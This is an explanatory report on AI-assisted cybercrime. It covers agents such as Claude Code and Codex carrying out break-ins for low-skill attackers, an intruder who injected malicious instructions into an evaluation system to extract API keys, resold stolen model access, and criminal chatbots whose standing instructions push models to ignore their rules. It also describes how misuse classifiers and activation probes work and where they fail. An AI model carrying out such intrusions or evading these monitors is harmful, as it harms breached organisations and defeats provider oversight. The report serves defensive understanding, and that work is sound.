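Anthropic argues that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". It says that autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper to run, but that the severity of a breach depends on many other things. In several of the most serious compromises in its September report, a person directed every step of the operation.

Anthropic does not say which compromises it means, but several cases fit the argument. GTG-20006, whose operators chose each target, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on over half a million companies. In the ShinyHunters cases, Claude seems to have worked mainly as an assistant in the theft that affected thousands of client organisations, while the nearly autonomous token theft affected just over 40. The attacker in Mexico, who prompted Claude constantly,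 took hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to Hackread.

Highly autonomous attacks can also achieve little. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Unit 42, which investigated the attacker who let an agent choose its own targets, traced the confirmed impact to manual work. Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the targets' security settings stopped the fully automated attacks, while the attacker manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven more. The agent also accidentally put the attacker's files online, which let investigators see much of the operation.

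These examples show that an attack can be highly autonomous without being severe, and can be severe even when a person directs it closely. They cannot show that autonomy and severity are unrelated in general, because Anthropic chose notable cases and does not measure their harm on a common scale.

The risk scores that Guru and colleagues gave to 832 banned accounts do not show how much of an attack the model carries out either. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only about as many attack techniques (30) as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how the group had an agent link the techniques together. But the score adds the model's contribution to the actual or potential impact, so a high score may reflect serious harm as well as a large role for the model.

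The argument is also weaker for total harm than for a single breach, because cheaper attacks make more victims worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one-in-ten chance of earning $5,000, or $500 on average. The attack isn't worthwhile if it takes $2,000 worth of skilled labour, but it is profitable if an agent and a little supervision cost $100. Anthropic likewise expects attackers to carry out more attacks with less human attention to each.

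Speed can also make an individual breach worse, as in the ShinyHunters break-ins that took only hours, but some defences still work against a fast attack. In the ransomware case, Unit 42 found that existing rules on changing the code blocked the attacker's attempt to plant backdoors in the company's infrastructure settings.

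## Has AI made cybercrime easier or more common?

By making attacks cheaper and faster, AI may let beginners carry out break-ins that used to need an expert, even if the total number of break-ins stays the same. It may also raise the total by helping experienced gangs attack more victims, with no beginners involved. The evidence on beginners comes from individual cases and one large study of banned accounts, while the evidence on totals comes from official warnings and counts of reported breaches.

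### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a seller based in Britain had advertised AI-written ransomware on criminal forums. Anthropic concluded that the seller needed Claude to write and fix the difficult parts, such as the encryption and the features that hid the program from security software.

The buyers needed even less skill than the seller, but they already had other suppliers, since ransomware gangs have for years lent their software to other criminals for a share of the ransoms. Claude therefore made more difference to the seller than to the buyers, because it let the seller enter a trade that had been too difficult before. Anthropic named no victims of the product, so the case is evidence that a beginner could make and sell ransomware, but not that anyone used it successfully.

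### The amateur who broke into 14 companies

In June 2026, researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, about a server that an attacker had taken over and where he had installed Claude Code and Codex. They recovered more than 1,000 sessions with the two agents and had Claude write a program to help sort them. The files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

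The attacker made vague requests, and Claude researched the services a company had exposed to the internet, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and checked that it had got in. The attacker still had to be persistent. He used a thousand sessions for 14 victims, an average of more than 70 each, so many sessions probably went into failed attempts or other tasks.

The agents did not comply with every request. The logs include policy violations recorded during the sessions, and Help Net Security reports that the attacker easily got past most of the agents' safeguards, which implies that some worked. As in the Mexican government breaches, where Claude often refused, the refusals did not stop the campaign.

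TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the same logs revealed his identity and his location in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The agents had made up for his lack of skill at breaking in, but he was still careless about leaving evidence.

The case is good evidence that someone with little skill can now break into ordinary companies. It provides much less evidence about whether such a person can avoid getting caught, because a beginner who covered their tracks would be harder for researchers to find.

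CrowdStrike has described an attack that began with equally vague instructions. The attacker asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without saying which systems to examine or how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui presented the case while explaining how attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. The article's example of such a model is the openly available DeepSeek. A beginner may therefore not need Claude or ChatGPT to carry out this kind of attack.

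Short instructions are also weak evidence of low skill, because an expert who trusts the harness may type just as little. In the OALABS case, the researchers could judge the attacker's skill from a thousand sessions, which are much better evidence than one request.

### More than 600 firewalls in 39 days

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a broader campaign by a Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, whose skill Amazon's threat researchers rated as low to medium. Between January 11 and February 18, the attacker or group got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet) in over 55 countries.

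The attacker got in through administration pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second login step. The attack used no flaw in the firewalls themselves. Some organisations owned several of the devices, and some devices belonged to companies that manage networks for others, so the number of victims may be well below or well above 600.

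The firewalls' settings contained more passwords and a description of the network behind each device. The attacker used these to enter several organisations' internal networks and copy complete databases of staff login details. The attacker also targeted backup systems, as ransomware gangs often do before locking a victim's files. AWS treats this as possible preparation for ransomware but does not report that a ransomware attack followed.

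The attacker used models from at least two companies, one for most of the planning and tool-writing and another for help moving around inside a particular network. The plans included estimated success rates and times, along with citations to academic research on AI agents that hack. In one case the attacker gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the systems they had not been able to enter.

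This help was no longer enough when conditions differed from the plan. The models' commands were technically accurate, but the attacker could not repair a failed attempt or think of another approach. The attacker's notes list repeated failures because the victim had fixed the flaw, the service was unreachable, or the flaw did not apply to that version of the software. The attacker described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected", and usually moved on to an easier target when defences were good.

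AI mostly increased the scale of the attack and added little technical depth. Even the gain in scale is hard to measure. AWS reasonably argues that so many custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced team. But criminals were using ordinary scripts to try common passwords on exposed devices long before language models, and could have reached some of the 600 firewalls that way. AI probably helped more afterwards, when one person had hundreds of stolen settings files to sort and an unfamiliar network behind each one.

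### Does technical skill still separate the dangerous attackers?

These cases involve a few people whom investigators chose to write about. Guru and colleagues looked for broader patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. They summarised how each account had been used and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

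People used 560 of the accounts (67.3%) to develop malware with Claude, and 64.7% to disguise files or code. Half of the accounts involved 16 techniques or more. Guru and colleagues say that such a range might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier.

The accounts' risk scores, which run from 0 to 100, are partly based on technical skill. When the researchers removed skill from the scores, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in that score. The number of techniques had a similar correlation, at 0.27. Whether someone used the chatbot, the programming interface or a coding agent also made no clear difference.

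Moving between systems inside a victim's network was a better marker. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues conclude that what separates low-risk from high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how someone organises a model's work so that one stage of an attack leads to the next.

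The numbers support the claim about skill better than the claim about orchestration. MITRE's catalogue has no entries for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it as they did other techniques. Their main evidence for it is one case, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

The scoring may also partly explain why skill and risk are only weakly linked. Accounts score higher when the model contributes more, so a beginner who depends on Claude for everything can gain points that an expert who needs little help does not. This is sensible if the aim is to find accounts where the model makes a difference, but it does not mean that beginners are as dangerous as experts overall.

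Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. Requests shifted modestly away from tool-building and phishing, and toward searching for accounts and automatically copying data inside networks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also write that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. The percentages cannot show growth in the number of people, because they describe the mix of accounts within a sample that Anthropic selected.

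For the same reason, 67.3% is not the share of cybercriminals who write malware with AI. The sample leaves out people Anthropic never caught and people who used another company's model or none. The banned accounts with too little detail to classify may have belonged to people who asked for less. Malware will also be over-represented if Anthropic's systems are particularly good at recognising it.

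### What do the official warnings count?

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agent frameworks made for security testing, with effects ranging from outages to system takeovers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the framework getting the most attention was ARTEX, which was used against the South Korean banks.

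The NCSC gave no figures, and its officials had been more cautious shortly before. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (September 22, 2026), software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3 the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found.

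Three weeks later, the agency said the marked rise had begun in September. Reports from victims may have taken time to arrive. Both statements could also be true. If criminals are using agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, AI-assisted attacks can become much more common while the total number of attacks grows slowly.

The NCSC also linked the rise to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Only the resellers clearly involve the misuse of commercial models, and the agency did not say what share of the attacks used each.

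On December 5, the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The warning dates a series of campaigns to "at least October" and says they targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The bureau drew on victims' reports and its own investigations. It recognised automated attacks by their speed, how quickly the attacker changed a failed request, and the immediate use of newly found passwords.

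*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies targeted, and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These warnings are credible evidence that such attacks are widespread, since the agencies hear from victims directly, but "numerous" is too vague to compare with an earlier year.

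### Japan's October surge

Japan has published actual numbers. Its Personal Information Protection Commission receives reports from businesses when someone gains unauthorised access to personal data. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the totals for several periods, which make it possible to work out daily rates:

| Period | Reports | Days | Reports per day |
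|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 365 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 153 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 30 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 16 | 51.9 |

Subtracting September and October from the 2,094 reports since April 1 leaves an average of about 192 a month for April to August, or under seven a day. The October rate of about 52 a day was roughly eight times as high. Reports had nearly doubled from the previous year even before the surge.

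The number of breaches is probably higher, because the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. However, the headline figure of 260 million people counts many of them more than once. Six incidents each exposed the data of more than 10 million people.

None of these figures shows how many of the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's count covers unauthorised access by any method. The surge came just after the South Korean bank breaches and in the period covered by the British and American warnings. This timing is circumstantial evidence that AI played a part, but other things could have pushed up the number of reports.

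One of them is that companies share suppliers. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) reports on a private survey that found a surge in breaches through outside services, such as companies that send emails for others. If an attacker breaks into one such supplier and 100 of its customers each file a report, the count could rise by 100. News of large breaches may also lead other companies to check their systems and find intrusions that happened months earlier. A few events like these can make a large difference over a period as short as 16 days.

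### What does CrowdStrike's 89% increase count?

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* stated that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" increased by 89% in 2025. As worded, this counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI played a part in the attack. The figure could therefore include every break-in by a gang that uses a chatbot only to translate its emails.

The figure may also depend on when CrowdStrike learned that a group used AI. Suppose the groups it considered AI-enabled carried out 100 attacks in each of two years. If another gang that had always carried out 89 attacks a year started using AI in the second year, and CrowdStrike added it to the count, the total would rise by 89% even though the number of attacks had not changed. Comparing the same groups over both years would avoid this problem but would still not show that AI had caused any increase.

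### Old attacks, done faster

Official warnings support much of the sceptics' case. The NCSC wrote that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

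Criminals have also been slow to hand whole attacks over to a model. Four out of five accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, an agent that can run commands, but only about one in 15 used the model to move through a victim's network. The most common techniques changed little during the year. However, the study ended in March 2026, months before the rise the NCSC reported, and ready-made frameworks have since made attacks easier to automate.

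Even without new methods, faster attacks can cause a great deal of harm. Many organisations have lived with weaknesses for years because nobody got around to exploiting them. Suppose a company accidentally exposes a password and fixes the mistake a week later. Attackers who check its systems once a month have about a one-in-four chance of finding the password in time, while attackers using the same method every day are almost certain to find it. The NCSC similarly says that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

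Knowing that an attack was preventable is also little comfort to a victim. The owners of the 600 firewalls could have prevented the break-ins with better passwords and a second login step, which security experts had recommended for years.

The sceptics are right about well-defended organisations, where the firewall campaign and the Mexican breaches both stalled. Their argument is weaker as a prediction of total harm, because many organisations are not well defended. The NCSC forecast in May 2025 that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats by making parts of an intrusion more efficient, which does not require any new kind of attack.

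Defenders can use AI too, but David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. A company's automated defences may shut down its own systems by mistake, whereas an attacker whose agent makes an error may lose only one attempt. The FBI still advises organisations to let software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have people review the decision afterwards, because attacks carried out by AI move much faster than attacks by people.

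Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds such fires. On this view, attacks may become more common for a time and then harder to carry out, as organisations fix or replace neglected systems. The NCSC warned, however, that future attack frameworks may be harder to detect than today's if their makers prioritise stealth.

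## How do criminals get and keep access to the models?

An attack framework such as ARTEX needs a model to run on. Criminals who open their own account with a provider leave payment records and may lose the account at any time, so many use somebody else's. Stealing paid access to AI models is common enough to have a name, "LLMjacking", and Anthropic says such access is increasingly the only thing some criminal groups want.

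Thieves take API keys and login tokens, mostly from legitimate customers who have exposed them by accident. The thieves often sell these credentials through brokers to resellers. Resellers are third parties that sell access to a model, in many cases against the developer's terms. When a stolen key stops working, the reseller switches to another, so its customers can keep using the model even if each key lasts only a short time.

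Besides hackers, those customers include people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as China, Russia and Iran, and people who just want a discount. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps got most of its access this way. AI companies have used the same kind of network to copy Claude's abilities. People affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent ones they were using.

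Providers have difficulty judging a reseller's account because it can mix the requests of many unrelated people. If Anthropic suspects resale, it can require the account holder to prove their identity, and it bans account holders who fail to do so.

### What does a criminal gain from a stolen key?

Anthropic lists three gains, which it calls loot, compute and cover.

A thief can sell the stolen key itself. Rapid7 found stolen AI accounts for sale on a criminal forum and thinks this trade gets too little attention. An account may also contain uploaded files, source code or drafts of legal documents, so the thief may get company secrets along with the access.

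When criminals use stolen access to a model, the owner pays for the compute. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), victims in the worst cases that Google reported were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some owed $1 million in total before the access was cut off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a $100,000 bill can build up in minutes.

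David also describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys, which would explain how it can afford to offer unlimited use at that price.

Free computing removes the cost of tokens, which CrowdStrike saw as the main obstacle for hackers who use agents. Some criminals have built stolen API keys into their products. The security firm Bitsight found such keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

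Third, a stolen key hides the criminal, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's owner. The hacktivist in GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month and mixed their own requests with those of the owners. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such activity may look to the provider like an established customer using the model a little more than usual, and closing the account would also cut off an innocent company.

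The more computing a thief uses on a stolen key, the harder it is to stay hidden. Someone who runs up $100,000 in a day will soon attract the owner's attention, while someone who uses the key sparingly may go unnoticed for weeks. Resellers have less reason to be careful because they expect to use up each key and replace it.

### From hotel bookings to AI companies

Before moving on to the AI industry, the Russian-speaking intruder GTG-50020 broke into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one case, they took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it from either the victim or buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

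The intruder's first known victim in the AI industry was a vendor that ran an automated evaluation system. The intruder fed this system malicious instructions that made it reveal its credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several companies' models. The intruder then automatically switched to the stolen keys, for which the vendor was paying, and continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the same time.

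The intruder then attacked about 30 AI companies over four days, using much the same method. Anthropic does not say how many of them lost keys or data.

The intruder never reached their stated goal, an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic is well placed to know this because it runs the model and can see who uses it. It also says the stolen keys came from its customers and that the intruder never got into Anthropic's own systems.

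An AI vendor was still a sensible place to look for a restricted model, because developers sometimes give outside companies early or special access for testing. Anthropic has seen other groups try to reach such models through vendors, evaluators and programmes for trusted customers. The security of a model shared with partners therefore depends partly on how well those partners protect their access keys.

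In a separate scheme, the GTG-50020 intruder got around identity checks at other online services by tricking people into completing them and then taking over the verified sessions. Anthropic does not report that the intruder used this method to get access to Claude.

### A fake reseller of Claude

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and the software it gave them stole their Anthropic login details. The group then sold the stolen logins to other resellers.

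The customers paid for a model they did not get, and criminals could use their real accounts at their expense. Many probably did not notice the substitution, since two capable models may give similar answers to an everyday question. Anthropic does not name the substitute model or say how many people signed up.

A similar operation set up websites that claimed to offer discounted access to several companies' models. Visitors downloaded what looked like Claude Code or another popular AI tool, but the program collected all the passwords and login tokens on their device. It also kept running, so if a victim changed a password, the thieves received the new one too.

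These schemes harm people who are only looking for a bargain. They also suggest that stolen access is valuable enough for criminals to set up businesses to collect it.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft staff noticed that somebody was making sexualised images of celebrities with a key stolen from a customer of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform.

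Microsoft calls the network behind this Storm-2139. The network sold stolen access much as other criminal resellers do, though the images made with it were neither hacking nor fraud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and often sold it in several price tiers; and users, who made the images.

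In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let the company seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of breaking computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws and of generating thousands of harmful images. Three of the still-unnamed defendants had apparently not made any prohibited images, but Microsoft sued them for getting into its systems without permission. The complaint says that one defendant's software was designed to work with Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so other companies were probably losing money to the same people.

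In response to the lawsuit, some members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and some published the lawyers' personal details. One sender described a service with more than 3,500 users and suggested that its operators might have stolen millions from Azure. That would make the business much larger than the list of defendants suggests, but the sender was accusing others, and Microsoft did not confirm the figures.

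In March 2025 Microsoft referred the case to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol, according to Microsoft (2025). It had already dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if prosecutors brought charges, but it kept the right to refile them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions against cybercrime, says the seizures cut off the group's revenue. The list reports outcomes such as arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for some other cases, but it reports no arrests or convictions for Storm-2139.

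Microsoft described the members' reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The infighting suggests that the lawsuit frightened this group, but it doesn't seem to have deterred many others, since Google described a busy market for stolen access less than two years later.

### Criminal chatbots that ran on commercial models

Some criminals buy a chatbot that someone else has set up for crime. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks reported on two such products sold under the WormGPT name on BreachForums, a site where hackers trade stolen data. It found that they were likely based on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) describes the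 products as tools for writing phishing messages and malicious code.

The sellers had added standing instructions that pushed the models to ignore their own rules. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato, said this was not a vulnerability in Grok or Mixtral. xAI and Mistral did not respond to questions from The Record, according to its article *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*.

xAI runs Grok, so it could find the seller's account and close it, which would cut off all the buyers at once. Mixtral is an open-weight model, so Mistral may have no account to close. Only the Grok product, then, is clearly a case of criminals misusing a model that its developer controls.

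FraudGPT developed in a similar way. Rapid7 reports that it first appeared in mid-2023, cost a few hundred dollars a month, and later moved from standalone models towards thin wrappers around commercial ones. Its buyers mostly used it for fraud, such as writing scam scripts and designing fake login pages, rather than for complex malware.

Rapid7 also found that many criminals at the cheap end of the market still use free tools or stolen accounts on ordinary AI services. A criminal chatbot may give them much the same model at a higher price, and they would have to trust a seller who may be able to read every request.

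### Why is it hard to check whether a security test is authorised?

However they get access to a model, attackers commonly claim to be doing authorised security testing, as the extortionist in GTG-2002 did. The claim is hard to check because the same work is legal if the system's owner has agreed to it.

A system owner's consent to testing is usually recorded in a contract with the tester, outside the conversation, and the model has no reliable way to verify it. A user can supply a letter of permission, but it may be forged. The provider could ask the owner, but this would be slow, might reveal a confidential test, and would hardly be practical for every request.

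Bug bounty programmes make it even harder to tell whether a tester has permission. A company that runs one invites strangers to look for flaws within published limits, so a tester may have permission without having signed a contract. The ShinyHunters affiliate said they had claimed two bounties from their own victims. If this is true, they may have had permission for some of their work on a company but not for the rest.

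A provider also cannot rely on an attacker's tools to identify them. GTG-50020 used an open-source penetration-testing platform and kept a "scope file" for each target. Honest testers define a scope too, to record which systems the client has allowed them to access.

If providers refused all such requests, many defenders would lose a useful tool. Providers can instead vet security professionals in advance and give them wider access, but someone who steals a vetted customer's key might get that access too.

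### What should customers do?

Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys, and the software they connect to a model, as carefully as the credentials for their live systems. GTG-50020 found its first keys in such software. Microsoft recommends changing keys regularly, setting up alerts for unusual activity and requiring a second login step for critical accounts.

Rapid7 adds that companies should make somebody responsible for each AI account and limit the account's access to the data it needs. It also recommends that companies' plans for responding to a break-in cover stolen keys and accounts.

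Alerts are especially important because the losses mount quickly. A company that checks its AI spending only when the monthly bill arrives could owe a great deal before it notices a theft. A fixed spending limit would cap the loss, but reaching it could also shut down the company's own products.

Anthropic advises people to buy access to models only through authorised channels. David suggests treating a price far below the provider's own as a warning sign. Anyone who has installed software from a suspicious reseller should remove it, or have the device cleaned, before changing their passwords. Otherwise the thieves may collect the new ones.

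## How is the misuse detected?

A company that monitors its AI bill may notice a stolen key before the provider does. Providers run some checks while the model is working, and these can stop it. They run others later on stored records, when it may be too late to prevent harm. In one case from Anthropic's August 2025 report, a Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude producing the code.

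OpenAI checks for misuse both while its model is in use and afterwards. *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and a separate effort to detect abuse after it happens and disrupt the people behind it.

### Classifiers and probes

A misuse classifier is often a second language model that reads the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and scores them against a written policy. It can check an answer before the user receives it, or a command before an agent runs it. But an agent may take hundreds of steps, and running a second model at each one is slow and expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

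A probe is a much smaller classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Developers train the probe on examples of harmful and harmless use so that it learns which activation patterns are associated with harm. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

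Anthropic introduced probes to detect hacking in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and said it was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Google uses probes in Gemini.

Developers can also combine the two methods. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe classified the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to a language model, which checked only about 8% of requests. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The security news site SC Media reported that Anthropic's Fable model also has a two-stage check, which screens activations first and then uses a classifier.

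The Gemini study covered only what users send to the model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI built a probe that also follows what an agent does, and tested it on the company's model, Beam. They had a language model label each passage of 6,282 recorded sessions as harmful or harmless. When set to flag no more than 5% of innocent sessions in a trial set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model working from a written policy under the same limit, caught 72.7%.

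The comparison favours the probe because the process that supplied the test's correct answers also labelled the more than one million passages the probe learned from. The researchers also left out passages that this process could not settle, which are probably the ones a human investigator would find hardest too.

Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. About 8% of all attempts had succeeded without the probe, and fewer than 1% would have succeeded unnoticed with it. However, at least one attack went unnoticed for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

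### Why not ban every account that a filter flags?

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when criminals are rare. In an invented example, a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which makes 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Banning every flagged account would shut out about 111 innocent customers for each criminal.

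The provider could then run a second check, based on other evidence, on only the flagged accounts. If this check also catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 81 criminals and about 100 innocent customers remain, few enough for people to investigate.

The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. A professional security tester would probably set off two filters that both look at the text of requests. Evidence of a different kind, such as links to accounts the provider has already banned, is more useful. The provider can also wait, since the nine criminals the second check missed will probably keep using the model, which gives the provider more chances to detect them.

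Published test results can obscure how many false alarms a detector would raise in real use. Nearly half the sessions in Alfano and colleagues' test contained something harmful, whereas the share in real traffic is presumably tiny. Their probe flagged only 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but at that rate a million such sessions would produce about 5,600 false alarms.

A provider can act on weaker evidence if it only blocks a request, because an innocent user loses one answer rather than their account. But OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear to involve security. According to SC Media, Anthropic said that blocking traffic would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

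In May 2026, in one of Anthropic's biology cases, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for potentially dangerous virus research. Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the request's content and a link to a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude.

### What can an account reveal?

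Providers can learn a lot about an account without reading its requests, by looking at how its owner pays, where they connect from, how heavily they use the model and which other accounts seem to belong to the same people. Anthropic uses such information to find reseller networks, and tries to trace their accounts to a particular organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

Account checks can catch people before they ask the model for anything. On October 22, 2024, North Korean hackers who trick programmers with fake job interviews opened four accounts with Anthropic. Automated checks banned two of the accounts before the hackers had sent any prompts, and the hackers abandoned the other two. They had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported, so those reports probably helped Anthropic catch the accounts early.

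OpenAI also combines evidence from separate conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing this on conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message usually doesn't reveal the person's intent. For hacking, OpenAI monitors more of the context when it considers a user high-risk, and has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from such users.

Heavy or varied use isn't a reliable sign of danger, however, as Guru and colleagues found in their study of banned accounts.

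### Investigators and tips

Sometimes a person has to search for the misuse. Anthropic's investigators found the GTG-2002 extortionist this way, as well as the attacker who spent nine months targeting Vietnamese organisations. They found the Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, a tool that analyses conversations automatically while protecting users' privacy.

Investigators who find one account also need to know how far the operation extends. After detecting the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as it identified them. Its team used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

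Other cases start with a tip or a news story. Anthropic found the North Korean remote workers through public reporting, then used information that other organisations shared privately to identify more accounts. A filter for harmful requests would have found little to flag in the workers' everyday programming questions, so someone outside the company had to discover the false identities.

OpenAI's July 2026 investigation of a Cambodian scam network also began with a tip from WhatsApp. Victims and security firms find some attacks without the developer's help, as in the South Korean bank breaches and the cases discovered through exposed servers.

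### Crimes that look like ordinary work

According to Kramár and colleagues, harmful hacking requests closely resemble requests from defenders and somewhat resemble requests for programming help, which are even more common. Alfano and colleagues treated some activities, such as developing security fixes, as always harmless and others, such as stealing login details, as always harmful. They counted penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only if the user had a malicious purpose.

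The text may not reveal the user's purpose. In one of the researchers' synthetic sessions, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 did not. The researchers knew what the user was supposed to want because the session was synthetic. A provider that saw a real administrator shutting down an old system would have to guess the administrator's intent.

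An attacker can also split the work into tasks that each look legitimate, as the harness in the GTG-1002 campaign did when it gave Claude technical tasks. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but the group had already launched its campaign by then. Even an accurate filter would have had trouble catching the attack if it judged each request separately.

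The fake dating apps were similarly hard to recognise from any one conversation, but Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often shut down reseller accounts like the studio's. A provider may therefore close a fraudster's account without learning about the fraud. This interrupts the scheme, but nobody warns the victims and the case never appears in a report.

### What is missing from the provider's records?

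When criminals use a stolen API key, the payment details and history belong to an honest customer, so the provider has to look for a change in the account's activity.

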